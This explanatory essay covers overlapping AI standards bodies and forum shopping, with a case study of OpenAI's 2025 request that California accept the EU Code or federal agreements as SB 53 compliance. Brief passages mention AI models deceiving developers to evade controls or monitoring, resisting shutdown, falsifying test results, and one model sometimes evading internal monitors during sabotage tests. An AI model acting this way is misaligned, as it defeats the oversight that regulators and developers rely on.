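# How Frontier AI Developers and States Use Overlapping Standards Bodies to Their Advantage

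## Standards bodies for AI and how voluntary standards gain legal force

A standard is an agreed written specification of how to do, measure or manage something. Following one is voluntary unless a law or a contract gives it force. Many organisations now write standards and similar norms for artificial intelligence: international standards bodies, European committees, government testing institutes, intergovernmental organisations such as the OECD and the UN, and associations that AI companies founded. Some of this work covers how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should test and secure their models and report failures.

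One model can fall under several of these norms at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, a policy that OpenAI wrote for itself. OpenAI has a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves both as the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish and as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary code by which providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This document uses three numbered tiers for cyber risk. Tier 3 covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, which is close to how OpenAI describes Astra under the heading "Critical". The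 two documents may also define catastrophic risk differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also cites an ISO standard, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and advice from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

Anthropic does this too, like OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers risk assessments under both the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework for California and the EU.

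A regime complex is a set of institutions that partly cover the same subject, with no agreed ranking among them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted one for AI and warned that it would give dissatisfied governments more room for forum shopping, which means picking whichever existing venue seems most likely to give them the result they want.

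### What an alignment requirement is

An alignment requirement requires a developer to test for, report or limit a model's tendency to act against its intended goals, for example by deceiving people or evading oversight. Rules about misuse are separate because they address harm that a person intends. Lawmakers seldom use the word "alignment" and usually put these requirements under the heading "loss of control".

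California has a reporting duty of this kind. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. These incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer whose model does this can still satisfy the reporting duty by reporting the incident.

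The EU's Code of Practice, as written, goes further. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) presents the Code's Measure 4.2 alongside the developers' own policies. Under that measure, signatories decide whether to proceed with development, release and use based on whether they deem the systemic risks acceptable. Loss of control is one of those risks, so a bad enough finding should stop a release, but the signatory decides what is acceptable.

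OpenAI combines two such duties in its definition of loss of control. The definition covers the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is the European wording, and autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which comes from California.

### Who writes the norms

| Body | Who decides | What it produces | Power to enforce |
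|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (joint AI committee: SC 42) | National standards bodies, equal votes | International standards | None |
| CEN and CENELEC (joint AI committee: JTC 21) | National standards bodies, weighted votes | European standards | Over its own members only |
| CAISI (US) and AI Security Institute (UK) | Government officials, no vote | Model tests, research, guidance | None of their own |
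| OECD | Member governments, by consensus | Principles, reporting schemes | None |
| UN and its agencies | Member states, usually one vote each | Resolutions, recommendations, telecom standards | None over developers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Technical reports, shared practices | None |

**ISO and IEC.** The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission are private organisations. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains that their members are national bodies, each with an equal vote. The two set up their joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017, with an American secretariat. ISO lists the OECD, UNESCO, the World Trade Organization and the European Commission among the organisations in liaison with it. According to ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's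 participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Companies have no vote, though their engineers do much of the drafting. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Fort complains that the process is slow, that standards are typically revised only every five years and that most of the texts are behind a paywall.

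**CEN and CENELEC** are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a European standard needs 55% of the votes cast in CEN, from countries with at least 65% of the population of all those voting. CENELEC uses its own vote weights and requires 71%. The larger difference from ISO is that once the full membership has approved a standard, every member must implement it nationally, including those that voted against it. A "standstill" rule also forbids members to publish a national standard that contradicts the European one or adds requirements within its scope, so a national body that finds the European standard too weak cannot supplement it with a stricter one. It can, however, adopt an ISO or IEC standard unchanged where no European one exists yet.

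The US and Britain have national institutes that test AI models themselves, which standards committees do not do. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Both had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, treats the renamings as part of a wider political retreat from the word "safety". CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their models before release. Its access depends on those agreements, and a test result has no legal effect until another authority acts on it.

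The **OECD** has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, which decide by consensus. In 2019 they adopted AI Principles as a recommendation, a political commitment that no court can enforce. The organisation also collects companies' reports on how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023.

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI are not binding. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The International Telecommunication Union is the UN agency closest to a technical standards body, but Fort cites critics who say its procedures are lax and open to politically motivated proposals. Several important participants, including some major US companies, have dropped out.

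**Industry groups.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It publishes technical guidance, and only member companies have a say in it. Companies also sign pledges, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Of nine frameworks that CSIS compared, the Seoul pledge and a legislative proposal from Anthropic had the lightest measures. CSIS attributes this to a preference for flexibility and does not assume that the companies want less safety. That seems fair, because the comparison covers what the texts require, not how the companies behave.

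### Types of standard and what each can carry

Fort borrows a taxonomy that classifies standards by purpose. Four kinds matter for alignment, if one counts performance thresholds separately from methods for measuring performance.

Terminology standards define terms. The main example is ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology. These standards create no duties themselves, but their definitions can determine what a duty covers. For example, if a rule on "loss of control" defines the term only as a model resisting shutdown, the rule does not cover a model that quietly falsifies its test results.

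Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI cites, specify who assesses a risk, who signs off and what records a company keeps. They could include a procedural alignment requirement, such as assessing the risk of deception before every release. A company could then comply whatever the assessment found, and its certification would cover only the procedure, not the model.

Unless a duty to test comes with a measurement standard, each developer picks its own test. SC 42 is developing a series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, but none of the committee's major standards listed in the Luxembourg data sheet mentions deception or loss of control in its title. The closest are guidance on human oversight and guidance on the risks of generative AI. This is probably partly because the science is not ready. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report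 that small changes to a test's wording can shift its results considerably, and they quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

The strongest alignment requirement would be a performance threshold, a level of behaviour or capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. So far developers mostly write these themselves. OpenAI places a model in Tier 2 for loss of control if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. The company calls these tiers exploratory. The Astra system card reports that the model can "sometimes" evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, but no outside measurement standard determines whether this counts as "reliably". Without an agreed test, the developer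 decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and OpenAI describes its own decisions about thresholds as holistic judgements.

Fort thinks safety thresholds suit small groups of like-minded states, because a threshold reflects how much risk a group will accept. Bodies with large, diverse memberships are better suited to work such as developing shared methods for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). If Fort is right, the bodies with the broadest legitimacy are the least likely to produce standards that could stop a model's release.

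### How a voluntary text gains force

**Citation in law.** As Fort notes, voluntary standards can become binding when policymakers refer to them in regulation. A legislator can make one named standard compulsory or cite standards much more loosely. California took the looser approach in SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it approaches national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but does not require it to follow any particular one. This disclosure requirement may well be why OpenAI lists so many of them.

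Under the same law, a developer that breaks its own published framework faces monetary penalties, even though no standards body wrote that framework. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive had described as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk on the company's scale. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them an incentive to promise less in those frameworks.

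In the EU, a company that follows an officially listed harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove compliance another way. CEN and CENELEC are writing such standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), they concern high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's category for sensitive uses. The Code of Practice covers the duties on general-purpose models instead.

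A recognition clause accepts compliance with one framework as compliance with another. It can spare a company from doing the same paperwork twice. It can also weaken requirements, because if the accepted framework is less strict, companies can comply with it instead of the stricter one.

**Procurement.** A buyer can write a standard into a contract, and a supplier that falls short is then in breach. OpenAI says it aligns its security programme with four ISO standards on information security and privacy and backs it with outside audits. Large customers routinely ask software suppliers for that kind of evidence, and their demands probably do more than any regulator's to get suppliers to follow such standards. A government that buys a lot of AI could ask for alignment testing in its contracts without passing a law.

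In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. A published standard is evidence of that, but it is not conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most of the industry did without them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence demands. A frontier developer that had followed every norm of the Frontier Model Forum could cite this in its defence and still be found negligent.

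Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to create unnecessary obstacles to trade. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, from the parent committee of SC 42, lists the WTO's six principles for deciding which standards count as international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. ISO and IEC designed their procedures to satisfy these principles. A closed association of companies would struggle to meet the requirements for openness and for impartiality and consensus.

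Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government could cite a weak ISO standard on AI testing against another country's stricter rule, and that country would have to justify the difference. But only governments can bring a WTO dispute, so a developer would need one to bring the case on its behalf. The agreement also covers goods and not services, and it is far from clear that a model customers use over the internet counts as a good.

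## What research on overlapping institutions says about choosing between them

Since the early 2000s, scholars of international relations have studied how governments choose between overlapping institutions, mostly in fields such as seeds, patents, trade disputes and public health. Governments made most of these choices, sometimes under pressure from companies. AI developers depend less on governments because they can sign a code of conduct or found an industry body themselves, but the terms scholars developed for governments describe developers' choices fairly well.

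### Seeds and deliberately conflicting rules

Raustiala and Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, to explain who owns the genetic material in plants. For most of history nobody owned it, and anyone could take a seed or a cutting. During the twentieth century governments made it property through five separate sets of international rules that nobody had designed to fit together.

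The first open clash came in 1983. The 1961 UPOV convention had given plant breeders, most of them in industrialised countries, rights over the new varieties they developed. Developing countries complained that they had to pay for improved varieties bred partly from their own wild plants, for which they had received little. A coalition of mainly Latin American countries took the complaint to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a UN agency open to all states, where developing countries dominated. The resulting Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources declared all plant genetic resources, including varieties that breeders had improved, a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. A new strain of wheat could therefore be private property under UPOV and common property under the Undertaking.

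Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency. Governments write a rule in one body that contradicts a rule in another, expecting the conflict to force a renegotiation. The Undertaking achieved little this way. It was not binding, eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations, and industrialised countries went on collecting wild plants freely while refusing to share improved ones. In 1989 the FAO added an "agreed interpretation" that blurred the conflict enough for most of the holdouts to join, although the United States, Canada and Japan stayed out. Developing countries then changed their minds, as they had come to believe, because of biotechnology, that their forests held valuable genes. In 1991 a second annex declared that states had sovereign rights over their plant genetic resources.

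A similar conflict followed between two treaties. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity required governments to share the benefits of genetic resources fairly with the countries that provided them, and included language that could place intellectual property below environmental and development aims. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, required members to protect new plant varieties, either with patents or with an effective system of their own. Broadly the same governments belonged to both, but their environment ministries ran the biodiversity talks and their trade ministries ran the TRIPS talks. The same could easily happen with AI, where a country's standards body, digital ministry and security agency may each attend a different venue.

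Raustiala and Victor found only a few instances of deliberate conflict between rules. More often, negotiators with a deadline and a crowded agenda chose vague wording and left the details for later. The TRIPS clause on plant varieties was one such compromise. Governments planned to review it in 1998, but by the end of 2003 they had barely started. A contradiction between two AI rules is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it.

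Governments usually tried the easiest repair first, reinterpreting the rules until the conflict disappeared. They also used savings clauses, which are supposed to keep a new treaty from changing obligations under an older one. They negotiated a new agreement only as a last resort. For example, an international network of crop research centres kept seed collections open to everyone, which conflicted with the control that the biodiversity convention had given to states. The network considered splitting its collections into samples from before and after 1992, but this was hardly workable because a modern crop variety can descend from dozens of strains. In 2002, after about a decade, an FAO treaty put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Companies that sell products bred from the pool pay part of their profits into a fund.

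### Moving the rule-making to another venue

Regime shifting means moving rule-making on a subject to another venue in order to change the rules over time. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer developed the idea in a 2004 study of disputes over TRIPS, which itself resulted from an earlier shift.

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, trace that earlier shift to American companies that wanted stronger patent protection abroad. The companies first went to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in which each country has one vote. Developing countries wanted lower minimum standards for themselves, and the talks stalled. The United States and other rich countries then put intellectual property on the agenda of the trade negotiations that created the WTO. Developing countries thought they could limit the discussion mainly to counterfeit goods, but they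 were given a nearly finished draft that they had to accept if they wanted the tariff cuts. The United States was also threatening trade sanctions. Under TRIPS, every WTO member must meet minimum standards of protection, and other members can enforce them through the WTO's dispute system.

Poorer countries responded with shifts of their own, taking the argument to bodies concerned with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, where officials and other governments were more sympathetic. Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* summarises Helfer's account of how this worked. Developing countries encouraged organisations such as the World Health Organization (WHO) to issue statements on balancing intellectual property against public health. They then cited these statements in the WTO and negotiated to have the exceptions written into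 the global rules. They did not fundamentally relax TRIPS, but they secured more flexibility than American and European rights holders wanted. They were also better able to resist American pressure for bilateral deals stricter than TRIPS.

The rich countries had the easier task because they could tie patents to market access. The poorer countries mostly obtained non-binding texts, which helped them once they brought them back to the WTO. A favourable document from the OECD or an industry association is also non-binding until someone with legal authority adopts it.

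### Shopping for a ruling

Forum shopping is usually quicker and narrower than regime shifting. In Alter and Meunier's account, a forum shopper wants a favourable decision on a specific problem, while a regime shifter wants to reshape the rules. An actor can use forum shopping as one step in a longer regime shift, so a single choice of venue may not show which one the actor is pursuing.

Trade disputes are a good place to study how governments choose between institutions, because a government that belongs to a regional trade agreement can often file a complaint there, file it at the WTO, or not file at all. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that governments consider how useful the precedent would be to them later, as well as their chance of winning. A WTO ruling bears on a country's trade with all the other members,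 while a regional ruling bears only on its trade with a few partners. The wider reach of a WTO precedent helps a government that expects to bring similar complaints against others, but it can hurt one that has similar measures of its own to defend.

Busch examines two disputes between members of NAFTA, then North America's regional trade agreement. Mexico used NAFTA to challenge American import restrictions on brooms, while the United States took its complaint about Canada's treatment of foreign magazines to the WTO. An AI developer making a similar calculation might accept a strict test from a small national institute if other regulators are unlikely to copy it, yet oppose a milder test in ISO because dozens of countries could adopt it.

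The choice of venue can also determine which part of a dispute is heard. During a long dispute with the United States over sugar, Mexico taxed American soft drinks. Mexico wanted a NAFTA panel to consider the whole dispute. The United States brought only the tax to the WTO and won, while Mexico's NAFTA claim about sugar went undecided.

Forum shopping may be less common than all this suggests. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, finds that governments tend to take the hardest trade issues to the WTO and settle easier ones elsewhere, partly because WTO rules restrict coercive tactics that governments could use outside it. Davis still thinks that lobby groups and governments try to pick favourable rules. But if hard problems go to one venue and easy ones to another, a difference in results is weak evidence of how lenient either venue is.

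### Founding a rival body

Governments can also create a new venue, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. They group this with regime shifting under the term "contested multilateralism". The term applies when a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity from an existing institution to another one, old or new, whose rules or practices conflict with the first institution's established rules or significantly modify them.

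They also argue that this is likely only when the coalition has failed to change the institution from within and has somewhere else to go. If the coalition's threat to leave is credible, the institution will usually adapt, and no rival is needed. A rival becomes likely when the institution does not believe the threat or when a member with a veto blocks the change.

Germany thought the International Energy Agency, which dated from the oil crisis of the 1970s, was too focused on fossil fuels to promote renewable energy. With support from Denmark and Spain in particular, Germany led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, against resistance from the United States and the older agency's staff. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference. By January 2013 the signatories included the United States and all but two of the older agency's other members, and the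 older agency had become more positive about renewables.

Rival institutions can be stricter than the ones they challenge. In the mid-1990s the only treaty that regulated landmines was very weak, and attempts to strengthen it made little progress. Campaign groups and sympathetic governments negotiated a separate treaty banning landmines, the Ottawa Convention, which governments signed in December 1997 and which took effect less than two years later. The United States, China and Russia opposed it. The coalition got a strong rule by going ahead without the countries whose armies mattered most. A strict AI agreement that left out the countries with frontier developers would have the same weakness.

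### Telling the strategies apart

| Strategy | What the actor does | Do the rules have to conflict? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum shopping | Takes a specific question to the existing venue likeliest to answer it favourably | No | The American complaint about Canadian magazines |
| Regime shifting | Moves rule-making to another venue to change the rules over time | Not at first, but the aim is usually a different rule | Patents, from WIPO to the trade talks |
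| Strategic inconsistency | Writes a rule that contradicts one elsewhere, on purpose | Yes | The FAO's Undertaking of 1983 |
| Founding a rival body | Creates a new venue to challenge an old one | Yes, or their practices or missions must | The International Renewable Energy Agency |
| Substitution | Asks one authority to accept compliance with another venue's rule | No | A recognition clause |

The theorists named the first four strategies, though not all in these words. Substitution needs its own row because it probably describes many of the reported AI cases better than strategic inconsistency does. Suppose one law requires a developer to report a serious incident within 15 days, and a voluntary scheme asks for one report a year. These rules don't conflict, since a developer can send both reports. But if the developer persuades the state to accept the yearly report in place of the 15-day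 one, it escapes the stricter duty without anyone writing a conflicting rule.

Calling a case strategic inconsistency requires evidence that somebody drafted the second rule to undermine the first. To show substitution, it is enough to find the request and compare the two rules. If they are equally strict, the substitution does no harm.

The theorists also disagree about why actors create inconsistent rules. Raustiala and Victor expect lawyers and diplomats to treat a glaring contradiction as a problem to fix, so creating one puts the issue on the agenda. Alter and Meunier think actors may just want more freedom to choose which rule to follow. They expect governments to clear up the ambiguity if their goals are similar, but otherwise to block clarification. If Alter and Meunier are right, contradictions between AI rules could last as long as the major powers disagree about how strict the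 rules should be.

### An illustration of the incentives

The following numbers are invented, only to show how the incentives work. Suppose that taking part in a venue is worth p × v − c to a company, where p is the chance of getting the rule it prefers, v is that rule's value to the company, and c is the cost of taking part.

- A binding venue, where a good result is unlikely but valuable: 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10.
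- A voluntary venue, where a good result is likelier but worth less: 0.7 × 40 − 5 = 23.
- The same voluntary venue, if its rule also counts as compliance with the binding one: 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65.

The recognition clause adds 42 to the value of the voluntary venue, so the company could reasonably spend up to 42 lobbying for the clause, more than either venue was worth to it beforehand.

The clause also changes whether the company should take part in both venues. Without it, the company gains 10 + 23 = 33 by attending both. When the clause applies, one success is enough. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76, and attending both is worth 0.76 × 100 − 15 = 61. The company gets slightly more, 65, from the voluntary venue alone, so it is better off leaving the binding venue.

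The formula leaves out another reason for a company to stay, which is that the binding venue may adopt a harsh rule while the company is away. A recognition clause weakens this reason too, because a company that follows the accepted alternative no longer has to follow the harsh rule.

A regulator can limit the effect by recognising only rules as strict as its own. Suppose the chance of getting a light rule that still qualifies then falls to 0.2. Counting only rules that qualify, the voluntary venue is worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, against 10 for the binding one. The remaining difference of 5 comes entirely from the lower cost of taking part, which is a legitimate reason to prefer a venue.

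Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the research suggests what influences them. Voting rules and membership affect p, as the American companies found at WIPO. Busch's point about precedents applies to v, because a rule that other countries will copy is worth more to a company that likes it. Expertise and speed mostly lower c, although a venue with better experts may also produce a rule that is better for everyone.

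### Whether overlap does harm

*Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes* (Pratt, 2015) borrows the term "regulatory arbitrage" from finance, where firms arrange transactions to take advantage of differences between regulations. States can do something similar when institutions overlap, and if they all prefer the least demanding rule, the body with the weakest rules gains authority. Overlap can also waste effort, as when two Asian and Pacific forums, APEC and the ASEAN Regional Forum, each ran workshops on preventing cyberterrorism in 2011 and early 2012.

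Alter and Meunier report research by the political scientist Judith Kelley on governments that chose among rival election monitoring organisations. Some governments encouraged friendly monitors, made it very hard for unfriendly ones to work, and used the differences between their reports to defend suspect elections. The monitors also competed for attention, so they concentrated on capital cities, where the journalists were. A developer that can choose which outside group tests its model has a similar opportunity, and testers competing to be chosen have a reason to keep the developer happy.

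Kelley also found advantages in having several monitors, which brought in more resources and offered a way around deadlock in any one organisation. Kelley suggests that fewer governments might have let observers in if the UN had become the leading monitor.

Overlap can lead even a powerful institution to correct its procedures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council added many people to a list of terrorism suspects whose assets every member state had to freeze. Those people had no proper way to appeal. Morse and Keohane describe how the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions to Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The Security Council then created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal, and in 2011 it decided that the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone would stand unless the sanctions committee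 overruled it by consensus. By 2013 this process had removed 26 people from the list and refused three requests. Several governments had sought better safeguards for years without much success, and their case became credible only after the court's rulings.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use older regimes to examine whether a single international body would govern AI better than several separate ones. A central body could be more efficient, carry more political weight and deter forum shopping. It could also be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. The landmine campaigners solved that last problem by leaving the great powers out. The researchers conclude that much depends on the design, and that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation because it would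 be hard to replace.

Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024), in *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward*, think that rivalry between states makes an ambitious new institution unrealistic for now. They recommend strengthening the existing weak regime complex by improving coordination between its members and giving them more capacity. The two papers are closer than the labels "centralised" and "dispersed" suggest. They disagree mainly about whether the existing bodies can learn to coordinate before somebody exploits the gaps between them.

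There is some evidence that overlapping institutions can coordinate by deferring to one another. Pratt's *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018) examines institutional deference, in which one international organisation accepts another's exercise of authority. A body might endorse another's rules instead of writing its own, which reduces conflict and lets each specialise. Records from counterterrorism, election monitoring and intellectual property contain more than 1,200 instances. On average, though, an organisation deferred to any particular other organisation in only about 6% of its policy documents in a given year. Deference was about half as common between intellectual property bodies as between counterterrorism bodies, which fits the long fight over TRIPS.

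According to Pratt's 2015 paper, organisations are more likely to coordinate their rules when they share many members, when they have well-developed institutional structures, and when one large organisation can serve as a focal point. Elsig, Kim and colleagues add that a regime complex can become more hierarchical over time as the links between its agreements multiply. So the lack of an agreed ranking need not be permanent.

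For AI, this suggests that ISO and the European committees should coordinate fairly well, because the same national standards bodies sit in both. The European rule that lets members adopt ISO standards unchanged is already a form of deference. The Frontier Model Forum's members are companies, and it shares none with ISO, so there is less reason to expect its guidance to agree with ISO's. This is an extrapolation, since Pratt studied organisations of governments, and engineers from the same companies may well work in both the Forum and ISO.

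Deference and substitution can look identical because in both cases one authority accepts another's rule. They differ in how strict that rule is and who asked for it. A regulator improves its own rule when it adopts a better test from a more expert body, but weakens it when it accepts a weaker test because a developer lobbied for it, which can have a large effect on penalties.

### Evidence of motive

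A company may prefer an industry forum to a government committee because it wants a weaker rule, because it thinks the forum has better engineers and will finish years earlier, or both. A company with both motives will mention only the second, more respectable one in public. A few kinds of evidence help to tell the two motives apart.

**Timing** is often the easiest to establish. In Morse and Keohane's account, actors look elsewhere after an institution has blocked the change they want. A developer that turns to a new venue just after losing a vote, or just before a strict rule takes effect, looks more like it is seeking advantage than one that was already working there before anyone proposed the rule. Timing alone can mislead, though, because actors also leave institutions that prove incompetent.

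The history of vaccine policy illustrates this. In 1990 a group of organisations set up the Children's Vaccine Initiative to cover everything from basic research to delivery. The WHO took it in as a subordinate programme, restricted its work with industry, and closed it in 1999. Health advocates, with major support from the Gates Foundation, then founded a separate alliance, now known as Gavi, in 2000. This resembles the move from WIPO to the WTO, but the founders' main complaint was that the WHO was managing vaccines badly. Commercial advantage played some part, since industry gained a larger role, but Gavi also took on work that the WHO had neglected.

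Comparing the old and new rules also helps explain why an actor changed venues. If the new rule is at least as strict as the old one, as with landmines, it is hard to argue that the actor moved to escape regulation. If the new rule is weaker in exactly the places where the actor had objected to the old one, seeking advantage is the better explanation. A difference between the rules is weak evidence on its own, because a technical body may drop a requirement that cannot be reliably tested, as will often be the case in AI.

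An actor's later requests matter more than its choice of forum. A developer that wants expert guidance can get it from an industry forum and still comply with the law. If it asks for the forum's rule to replace the legal one, the forum's expertise explains why the rule might be good, but not why the legal duty should be removed. The developer might want to avoid duplicated paperwork, which can be tested by asking whether it would accept a clause that allows replacement only when the two rules are equally strict.

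The best evidence of why an actor chose a venue would be how it responds when the venue makes a decision the actor dislikes. A company that values a forum for its expertise should keep following the forum's advice when doing so becomes expensive. The governments Kelley studied failed a similar test when they obstructed the monitors they could not count on for a favorable report. Most AI standards cannot be tested this way yet, because the newer venues have not produced a rule that a major developer strongly dislikes.

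## OpenAI's request that California accept other frameworks as compliance

In the summer of 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and then commissioned an expert report. That report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. In early August the bill still required independent audits from 2030 and set penalties of up to $10 million.

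On 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a frontier developer as meeting the state's rules once it had signed a comparable framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), does not mention SB 53. OpenAI (2025) published it the next day with a post that gave CAISI as an example of a relevant federal agency.

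OpenAI's request would have let a developer substitute either document for state requirements in general, including any that had no EU or federal counterpart. The developer only had to sign the document, and the wording did not require the developer to keep to it afterwards. OpenAI was well placed to use this exemption, since it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code and had already committed to evaluations with CAISI.

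### The arguments for and against

Lehane mainly argued that California would duplicate existing rules, because the Code contained requirements similar to many the state was considering. OpenAI added in its post that about 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures and could produce a patchwork of laws that slowed innovation without improving safety.

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that all of them call for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It attributes this similarity partly to the same people working on several of them. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code, while Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote California's expert report and vice-chaired another of the Code's working groups.

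A state can reduce duplicated paperwork without giving up its own rules. SB 53 as enacted lets a developer put its transparency report in the system card it would publish anyway. OpenAI now uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU.

nomadsvagabonds (2025), in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a long reply on the newsletter platform Substack, makes a similar distinction. Harmonisation means aligning definitions and cutting repeated paperwork while each authority goes on enforcing its own rules, whereas substitution leaves the second authority with nothing to enforce. The reply concludes that Lehane was asking for substitution and calling it harmonisation. It also objects that there was no federal safety law for California to align with, and that OpenAI had not set out what such a law should contain.

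Lehane's second argument was that federal bodies, unlike states, can run tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. nomadsvagabonds accepts this for work such as classified research on biological threats, but points out that a state can require companies to publish their safety protocols, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers without testing models itself. This seems right. SB 53 did not set up a state testing laboratory, so CAISI's better testers were a reason to fund CAISI but had little bearing on whether California should pass the bill.

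Lehane also wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. He compared burdening those competitors to tying up California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. The argument is hard to assess because the letter does not identify any duty in the California proposals that would have slowed OpenAI down. The same reasoning would also weigh against the European Code, which OpenAI had volunteered to sign.

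Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers and warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation". CEQA is the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970s law that OpenAI blames for making housing much harder to build. SB 53 had none of the project-by-project reviews that made CEQA notorious, and it already applied only to large developers. At the end of August, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Some industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had the opposite complaint. They argued that the bill shouldn't focus on large developers, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek could also build a dangerous model.

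### What would have counted as compliance

Lehane proposed no minimum terms for a federal agreement, so the last column of this table shows what such an agreement could have left out and still counted as compliance.

| | SB 53, as enacted | EU Code of Practice | Federal safety agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required, with limited redactions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Could leave it out |
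| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Could leave them out |
| Whistleblower protection | Ban on retaliation; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | Basic examples of good practice; a separate EU directive gives legal protection | Could leave it out |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the Code, though the EU enforces the AI Act behind it | None under state law |

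The Code is stricter than SB 53 in several places. According to CSIS, the EU rules apply to models trained with a tenth of the computing power that brings a model under SB 53, and they cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. The Code also expects outside evaluation of a model unless a similar model is already considered safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the Code, a company that caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure would have two days to report it.

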